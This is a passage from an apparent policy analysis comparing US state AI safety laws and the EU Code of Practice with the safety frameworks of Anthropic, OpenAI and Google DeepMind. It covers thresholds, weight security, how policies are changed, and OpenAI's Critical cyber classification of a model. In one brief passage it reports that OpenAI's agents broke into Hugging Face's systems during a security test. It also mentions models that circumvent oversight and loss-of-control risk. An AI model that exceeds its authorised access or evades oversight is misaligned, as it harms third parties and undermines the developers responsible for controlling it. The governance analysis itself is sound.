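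| Governance | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk across the levels of the company, and give those responsible adequate resources. | Describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its processes. |
| Outside evaluators | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to a model already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. | Describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. SB 315 adds a separate annual audit of compliance. |
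| Internal use | Continue to use a model only if its risks are acceptable. "Use" includes the developer's own. | Describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight. |

A framework written for California would not cover all the risks that the Code requires in Europe. The Code includes harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. The state definitions do not include manipulation among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

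The requirements in the governance row also differ much more than the table shows. The Code describes one arrangement that will normally satisfy the regulator. A board committee oversees risk, an executive such as the head of research manages it, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. So if Larkfield's head of research wants to release the model, someone else at the same level is responsible for checking the case for release. Under the state laws, the head of research could both manage and monitor risk, as long as Larkfield described the arrangement truthfully.

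### Describing an approach or following set steps

The state laws largely require a developer to describe its approach and then follow it. The EU Code also prescribes risk management steps. A signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. At a minimum, it must complete this cycle before it puts the model on the market.

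This can matter a lot for outside evaluation. Suppose that Larkfield, now large enough for the full state duties, doubts that outsiders would learn much before release. In California, it could write in its framework that it hires outside evaluators only when its own staff lack the expertise. It could then apply that rule and release the model without hiring any, because SB 53 does not separately require them. A signatory of the EU Code would have to look for outside evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and give them adequate access and time. If the search failed, the company would have to count the missing evidence as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

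California chose disclosure partly for political reasons. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter 2024 bill because he found it overly burdensome to developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills stalled and those that mirrored industry practice passed. The realistic alternative to a disclosure law may have been no law. That explains why the laws require disclosure, but it is weak evidence that disclosure reduces risk more than prescribed steps would.

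A better argument is that the science is immature. If a statute named particular tests, companies could have to keep running them after models had learned to recognise them, until the legislature amended it. A company that describes its own methods can replace a bad test within weeks. Publication also lets other developers copy a good method. Legislators did not claim that this would be enough, and wrote in the findings of both AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York act that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

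The EU Code deals with the same problem by mostly not naming tests. It requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. The standard therefore rises as methods improve. The Code's recitals also recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better results more efficiently. This answers much of the objection that prescriptive rules become outdated, but it makes it harder for developers to predict what they must do. Larkfield cannot tell from the text alone whether its biology trial of 100 graduates is good enough, and the AI Office may disagree with its conclusion. The experts who led the drafting also expected the text to need updating, so they asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to issue guidance in the meantime.

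The main weakness of disclosure laws is that they don't make companies' frameworks comparable. Larkfield's biology threshold is a doubling in the graduates' success rate. A competitor might choose a score of 70% on a set of laboratory questions. Both companies could satisfy SB 53, but a reader of both frameworks couldn't tell which threshold was stricter. New York's legislators wrote in their findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary, yet the act contains no template. The state office that will administer the act may add reporting and publication requirements by rule, so it could still introduce a common format.

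The EU Code only partly solves this, since each signatory defines its own tiers of risk. But the tiers must be measurable, every company must cover the same four risks, and the report on each model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could use that material to compare Larkfield with its competitor. The public would see much less because, as METR (2026) notes, a signatory need only publish a summary of its framework, and only as far as is needed to assess or reduce the risk. In California, anyone can read the framework itself, apart from redactions.

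Detailed rules make most sense where good practice is already settled. Computer security is a much older field than testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the Code is accordingly more prescriptive about it. The Code specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security for model weights but lets companies define their own risk tiers. The state laws require companies only to describe their approach in both areas. That is easy to defend for risk thresholds, but legislatures could have set a minimum standard for weight security with little danger of entrenching bad science.

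### A sufficient entry and an empty one

Weight security is also a good subject for seeing what separates a useful entry from an empty one. Larkfield's first draft reads:

> Larkfield takes the security of its model weights extremely seriously. We apply industry-leading controls that are appropriate to the risk, and we improve them continually as threats evolve.

No fact about Larkfield's computers or staff could prove that the company had broken this. Its second draft is different:

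> We protect unreleased weights against theft or alteration by a criminal group of about ten skilled people with several months and €1 million, and by any single employee. We do not expect these measures to stop a state intelligence service. A central register lists every device that holds a copy of the weights. We encrypt each copy in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt it only in temporary memory. No more than 25 employees can read the weights directly, and the head of security reviews who has this access every six months. Any attempt to copy weights to an unregistered device alerts the security team, which investigates within an hour. Before each release, we compare the weights with a stored digital fingerprint to detect tampering. An outside firm tries to steal the weights every year and reports the results to the board's risk committee.

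An inspector could ask for the register, count the names on the access list and read the records of past alerts. Most of the measures follow the EU Code's security appendix, and the criminal group closely matches the Code's definition of a non-state attacker. The limit of 25 people, the one-hour deadline and the fingerprint are Larkfield's own. The fingerprint matters because the American laws cover unauthorised modification as well as transfer, so an entry that dealt only with theft would be incomplete.

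The first draft probably falls short even under SB 53, because it names no cybersecurity practice. The New York and Illinois acts define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and the draft contains none. But the three laws set no minimum number or quality of practices, so if Larkfield added only that it encrypts its weights, a California prosecutor would find it much harder to call the entry insufficient. The entry would be easier to challenge in New York, which requires detail.

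The second draft carries more legal risk. If 31 people gain access during a hurried launch, Larkfield has broken its own framework, and METR puts the maximum fine for that at $1 million per violation in California. The same lapse would not breach the first draft. Larkfield could reduce this risk by letting the head of security approve extra access for up to 30 days, with a written reason for each person. The company could then follow the rule even in a busy week, and an inspector could still check that it had.

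Vague wording would help Larkfield much less as a signatory of the EU Code, because it would still have to meet the 25 security objectives and explain to the AI Office how it had done so. The regulator might also question the sentence about state intelligence services. A signatory must defend against non-state groups, insiders and any "other expected threat actors", and the developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from foreign governments. The Code does exempt a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

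Publishing the second draft in full might help an attacker. The state laws allow redactions to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security, and to comply with other laws. Larkfield might remove the one-hour deadline, because a thief who knew it would know how fast to work. Larkfield would then have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it could without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

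## Keeping company policy in line with public duties

A developer that writes a framework to satisfy a law has usually already published a voluntary safety policy. Those policies were the model for the law, and companies are still trying to shape the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

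SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's published framework enforceable, so each such company has to decide which of its existing promises to include in it.

### One document or two

The simplest solution is for a company to use a single policy for every purpose. The public and prosecutors then read the same text, and promises that go beyond the legal minimum gain legal force.

Suppose Larkfield has long told the public that outside evaluators test all its new models. SB 53 does not require outside testing. If Larkfield includes the promise in its only framework and then skips the test, it breaks the law. It could instead keep the promise in a voluntary policy and write a separate compliance document saying that it hires evaluators when its own staff lack the expertise. If it then skipped the test, it would break its promise to the public but probably would not break the law.

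The separation does not fully protect Larkfield. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could still be liable if it kept advertising tests it had stopped running. The choice of document also affects what a developer must disclose. The transparency report for a new model must include the risk assessments that a large developer carried out under its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An assessment made only under the company's voluntary policy may fall outside that duty.

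Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and keeps a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as what it calls its voluntary safety policy. It published the framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to set out its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

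California and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) use different ideas of a catastrophe. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An accident that killed 60 people could meet California's definition and still be far smaller than the events the RSP describes.

In other respects, the RSP requires more of Anthropic than SB 53 does. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and on internal models that add significant risk. About once a year, it will pay a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It must also give an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted Risk Report if the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information.

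Outside review has already produced a disagreement that the public would otherwise have missed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR examined part of the August 2026 report with access to the unredacted text and thought the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. SB 53 does not give any outside body comparable access.

The RSP also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals) that matched all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. This is some evidence that a goal can lead to work without legal force, although Anthropic chose the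 goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

OpenAI also has two documents. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach. The newer document is both the framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary commitment, can cover models that the laws do not. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws. OpenAI could therefore apply it to a small model distilled from a large one, even if the small model fell below every legal threshold.

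The compliance document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it includes harmful manipulation. *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, a short news summary by Marchetti, reports that the Preparedness Framework had dropped manipulation from its risk categories. European rules seem to have led OpenAI to cover the subject again, but not in much depth. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release. The EU Code requires measurable tiers for this risk too, and the full version of the document that goes to the AI Office may contain them.

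OpenAI's document shows how a company writes when a law makes its text enforceable. The yearly assessment and the 30-day limit for publishing changes match legal requirements. California lets the company decide what to say about outside expertise, and there OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input", which a prosecutor could hardly prove it had breached. The document does constrain deployment, however. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The word "acceptable" weakens this constraint, because OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

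Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI face the same choice for any model that the laws cover. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had voluntary policies before SB 53 passed, as Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill. Meta did not sign the EU Code, so its California document does not have to double as the Code's public summary. xAI needs a framework that also satisfies the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

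Having both a voluntary policy and a legal compliance document makes it easier for a company to tell the public one thing and the regulator another. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic has already shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He worries that less careful companies would exploit the same freedom. An honest reason for keeping two documents is that statutory definitions are narrow and a company may want to address risks outside them. But readers have to work out which promises have legal force, and the better-known document often has none. Companies could fix much of this by marking, in the voluntary policy, each promise that also appears in the compliance document.

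### Changing a framework

How firmly a framework binds a developer also depends on the rules for changing it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate (Morrison Foerster, 2025). After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need approval for the change or have to give advance notice.

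Larkfield could use this timing by raising its biology threshold from a doubling to a fivefold increase on Monday, then releasing the model that tripled the graduates' success rate on Tuesday. Larkfield would have to disclose the assessment in its transparency report, so an attentive reader might notice the tripling immediately. But the company could wait four weeks to explain why a tripling no longer mattered, and by then the model would be in wide use.

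A signatory of the EU Code would have less freedom to change a criterion, because it must record its reasons, and the AI Office would see the new text within days and could ask whether the new criterion was adequate. OpenAI also undertakes to assess its framework at least every 12 months and, under the Code, to draft a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework. The Seoul commitments include explaining changes publicly but set no deadline.

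Anthropic's voluntary rule for changing its policy is stricter than California's on timing. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

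None of these rules sets a standard for how good a justification must be. In version 3.3 of the RSP, from May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", as it put it on its policy page. A marked-up copy shows what changed, but readers can't tell from the stated reason whether the new threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

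Small edits to a policy can be significant. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop, instead of only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees capable of stealing it. That may well be right, but anyone who read only the headline thresholds would have missed the change.

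Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so an annual review does little to slow changes. Slowing them would not always be good. Version 3.1, for example, clarified a threshold that readers could have taken to mean either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and a rule that slowed every change would have left it ambiguous for longer. It would make more sense to let companies tighten a framework at once but require notice before they relax it. Neither California nor the EU Code makes that distinction.

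### What Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed

The largest revision of Anthropic's RSP so far, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge and separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its rivals do, from what it recommends for the whole industry.

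The difference between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is clearest for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including the developer's own staff and teams backed by leading states, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematically test its models' behaviour, and develop better attacks on its own safeguards. It could do all of this and still not meet the standard it recommends. Anthropic says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

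| Text | Promise | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| RSP, as the changelog describes it in 2024 | A "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Whenever safeguards are inadequate |
| RSP 3.0 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | When Anthropic has a significant lead, or when all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
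| Seoul commitments | Not to develop or deploy the model at all | In the extreme case, when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's own threshold |

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, and nothing in them makes the last promise depend on competitors. There are two ways to defend the new policy as consistent with the commitments. First, each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could define an intolerable risk by how much its model adds to the danger that others already create. Second, a company may change how it meets the commitments if it explains the change publicly, as Anthropic did.

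Neither defence is fully convincing. The permission covers how a company keeps its promises, but doesn't let it drop one. Under RSP 3.0, Anthropic could also judge the risk from the industry's systems to be high in absolute terms and still go ahead, partly because its own contribution is small. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop when a model's risk stays above the threshold. Still, changing the policy would not in itself break the Seoul promise. Anthropic would break it only by going ahead with a model whose remaining risk exceeded the threshold it had set.

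Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

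Some invented numbers show what the argument needs. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer stops and the rest carry on as before, the chance falls:

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

The pause would leave the world no safer only if each of the other four developers became about a quarter more dangerous, going from a 2% chance to 2.5%. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much its presence at the frontier improves its rivals' conduct, and the policy gives no estimate of this effect.

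The case is stronger for some risks than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, the chances are not independent, and one company's pause achieves less than the calculation suggests. But if the risk is that a model escapes its developer's control, the developer can remove the danger from its own system by not building it.

Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He also asks why any other company should make the pledge if Anthropic can't. This loss of trust is serious even if Anthropic is right about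 collective action. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and others can rely on it only if they expect the company to keep it then. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition in 2023, when it first made the pledge.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

RSP 3.0 replaced the general pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. It calls a model "highly capable" if, roughly, it could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of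 risk, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

A more familiar kind of clause lets a company relax a firm requirement if a rival behaves badly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar footnote, so the pledge that Anthropic dropped in 2026 was never quite absolute.

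The two kinds of clause differ when nobody knows what a rival is doing. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place until OpenAI confirms that the situation has changed, whereas the duty to delay under RSP 3.0 does not begin until Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Such evidence will often be missing, because companies keep unreleased models and security measures secret. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

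Conditional promises can help companies cooperate. If two developers would each accept a delay provided the other did too, matching promises let both commit without fear of falling behind. But each must be able to see that the other is keeping its promise. Otherwise one company may mistake an undisclosed safeguard for a missing one and relax its own, which gives the other a reason to do the same.

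Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the total risk. If the company judges the industry's risk to be high, the report must also compare competitors' models and safeguards and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. These steps make a decision to go ahead more visible, but Anthropic's own leadership still makes that decision.

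SB 53 and the EU Code treat such clauses differently. A developer could include one in its SB 53 framework and use it legally, as long as it followed the clause and told the truth about the risk. A signatory of the EU Code would still have to satisfy the AI Office that the risk from its own model was acceptable.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so Anthropic had disclosed this because investors had a right to the information, and not yet under the safety rules. Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, because the first competitor clause would also have required clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

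On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business once the pledge was gone. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can decline to repeat it, and it had made no promise that outsiders could use to judge whether six weeks was enough.

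### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

These cases allow a rough test of the worry that companies will promise less once they can be fined for breaking their own promises.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI used "may" where the law left it a choice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a voluntary policy separate from the document that California enforces. A careful lawyer would probably recommend both practices. Anthropic expects its voluntary policy to go beyond current requirements in places, and keeping it separate lets the company do so without making every ambition a legal duty.

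RSP 3.0 is weaker evidence than its timing suggests that companies drop promises for fear of penalties. If that fear were the main cause, companies should cut promises from their compliance documents first and keep them in their voluntary policies. Anthropic had separated the two documents two months before it dropped its pledge, and the pledge was in the voluntary policy. Legal caution may still have played a part, since a company can be liable for misleading statements about risk wherever it makes them. But Anthropic's stated reason was that its rivals were under too little regulation, which is almost the opposite complaint.

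Compliance documents have also added promises. OpenAI's covers manipulation because the EU Code requires it, and OpenAI's statement that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable risk is now in a document that California can enforce. Two companies are too few to establish how enforcement affects promises, and nobody knows what either would have written without the laws. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that enforcement discourages precise promises where the company writes the content but does little to discourage them where the state sets a minimum.

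Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly". That is accurate for compliance frameworks. A company may still abandon a commitment if it publishes the new text and its reasons, and Anthropic did both when it dropped its voluntary pledge. A legislature that wants some promises to survive competition would have to write them into law and apply them to every frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes something close to this, a binding federal law that would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Such a law would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge.

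## Setting risk thresholds and acting when a model crosses them

Most of a developer's duties begin when a model reaches a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold largely decides when those duties apply. So far, mainly the companies have set them. Governments have named the harms that count, and some US states have specified in numbers how large those harms must be, but none of the main frameworks includes a probability at which such a harm becomes too likely.

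### Who decides what is too dangerous

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides when a severe risk would be intolerable. AGORA's copy of the text doesn't define "severe", but it calls for thresholds that align with international agreements the company's home government has joined. For example, an American company could not easily defend a threshold that tolerated help with biological weapons, because the United States is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Beyond that, companies have little to measure their choices against, since governments have not finished their plan for shared thresholds.

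The EU uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that come specifically from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss.

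The EU Code also defines its four named risks in relative terms. In the European Commission's text, a model poses a risk of cyber offence if, for instance, it significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the damage they can do. Each signatory has to turn "significantly" into measurable tiers and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

The California and New York laws use numerical thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of it. The final act adopted California's term and figures, which lowered the casualty threshold, and dropped the ban on deployment.

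The figures in the state laws specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. One company might act when it estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, while another might not act until its estimate reaches 1 in 100.

Companies also use different figures in their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU uses 50 deaths and $1 billion. A cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients would count under the compliance document but fall well short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

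### Capability and acceptable risk

A capability threshold, such as Larkfield's doubling of the graduates' success rate, is defined by what a model can do, while a threshold of acceptable risk is the amount of danger the developer will tolerate once its safeguards are in place. The Seoul commitments allow either kind. The EU Code combines them by having signatories define their tiers by capability but allowing them to go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

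To apply a capability threshold, a developer chooses a test and a pass mark. One of OpenAI's biology tests measures whether a model can find the errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the company's flagship model, the mark is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 PhD scientists. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI has less basis for choosing a mark for more dangerous capabilities. It set a preliminary mark for a protein engineering test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing one was difficult. Both marks are debatable, but anyone with the test and the model could check the score.

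Acceptable risk is much harder to measure. Suppose Larkfield will accept no more than one expected death a year from the misuse of its model. It estimates a 10% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for a biological attack in a given year, a 5% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 2% chance that the attack then works:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

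If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is:

0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 death a year

Larkfield is exactly at its limit, but every input is a guess. If each of the three probabilities could be three times higher or lower, the yearly chance of an attack could be anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370. If the death toll could also be ten times higher or lower, the expected harm ranges from one death every 270 years to 270 deaths a year. Those extremes are unlikely because they require all the guesses to be wrong in the same direction. But because Larkfield is at its limit, a modest error in any one of them would change the decision.

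The result of Larkfield's trial with graduates is uncertain too. Five of 50 succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 with it, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.2 to 7.6. The real effect could be less than a doubling. Larkfield could narrow that range in a few weeks by recruiting more graduates, but it has no similar way to check a probability of 1 in 10,000. It should expect a year without an attack whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. It would need about 3,000 such years to rule out the higher figure with 95% confidence.

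Multiplying probability by harm also hides a value judgement. It rates one near-certain death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as equally bad because the expected number of deaths is the same, yet many people would consider the second much worse.

Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't show whether a release is safe. A powerful model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download and alter. It makes sense to treat crossing a capability threshold as a warning and then judge the safeguards separately, which is roughly what OpenAI does.

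The EU Code requires signatories to add a safety margin to that judgement, to allow for abilities that their tests failed to bring out, improvements after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. Signatories may still express the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so Larkfield could follow the Code without committing to a figure like 1 in 10,000.

### Three companies' levels for the same risk

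OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. The danger is that new capabilities could arrive faster than people can test and control them.

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's top level, when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI defines this as either being a superhuman research scientist or producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

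Anthropic's threshold is lower, at roughly two years of AI progress in one year. Crossing it has less effect, because the duty to delay depends mainly on competitors.

Google DeepMind used a different measure in the September 2025 version of its framework. Its highest level for this risk applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers improving AI, at about the same cost. For a model that reaches this level, the company recommends stronger security for the weights and reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release or large-scale internal use.

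If research at all three companies became two and a half times as fast as before, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold but OpenAI would not. For Google DeepMind, it would depend on whether its models could replace whole teams, which a change in speed alone doesn't show. OpenAI's policy has the strongest response but also waits longest to use it, so a reader who compared only the responses would probably think the policy stricter than it is.

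### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each risk. At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards before release. At Critical, it creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention;
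- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level.

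The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a protected operating system within 12 hours.

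Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that last result, and the vagueness of "many" systems, to argue that Astra was still at High. It chose the more cautious classification, at some commercial cost, which is good evidence that a company can apply its own threshold honestly.

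### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI's response during development is harder to reconcile with its framework. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. The company also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still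 on hold, but smaller-scale training continued, and the revision of the framework was still to come. The two-week pause was partly a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

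OpenAI wrote in its compliance document that it has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out. By that practice, its duty to halt began on 7 August, although it was only possible then that Astra had reached Critical. The duty lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that its new controls were those safeguards. They included isolated test environments, encrypted model weights, and monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. But OpenAI's posts that month list new controls without setting out a general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. The evidence suggests that OpenAI slowed development and protected it better, but not that it halted development in the ordinary sense of the word.

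### What the public frameworks required

| Step | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Monitor how close the model is to the threshold | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and act first if it may soon not be | Follow the compliance framework; no separate duty to pause |
| 1 September: OpenAI declares Critical | Follow the published process, and continue only if OpenAI judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold | Assess the risk again with the new safeguards and a safety margin | Apply the compliance framework's rule on remaining risk, and make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
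| 3 September: release begins | Do not deploy if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the conditions in which it would no longer hold | Do not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds the level that the compliance framework accepts |

The EU entries for release apply to a model that OpenAI places on the EU market. In California, OpenAI's duties come mostly from its own compliance document, but the company put its instruction to halt in its voluntary framework. The compliance document's test for risk decisions is softer, and lets OpenAI approve continued development and internal use while the remaining risk is acceptable. So even if OpenAI broke its promise to halt, that probably did not violate SB 53.

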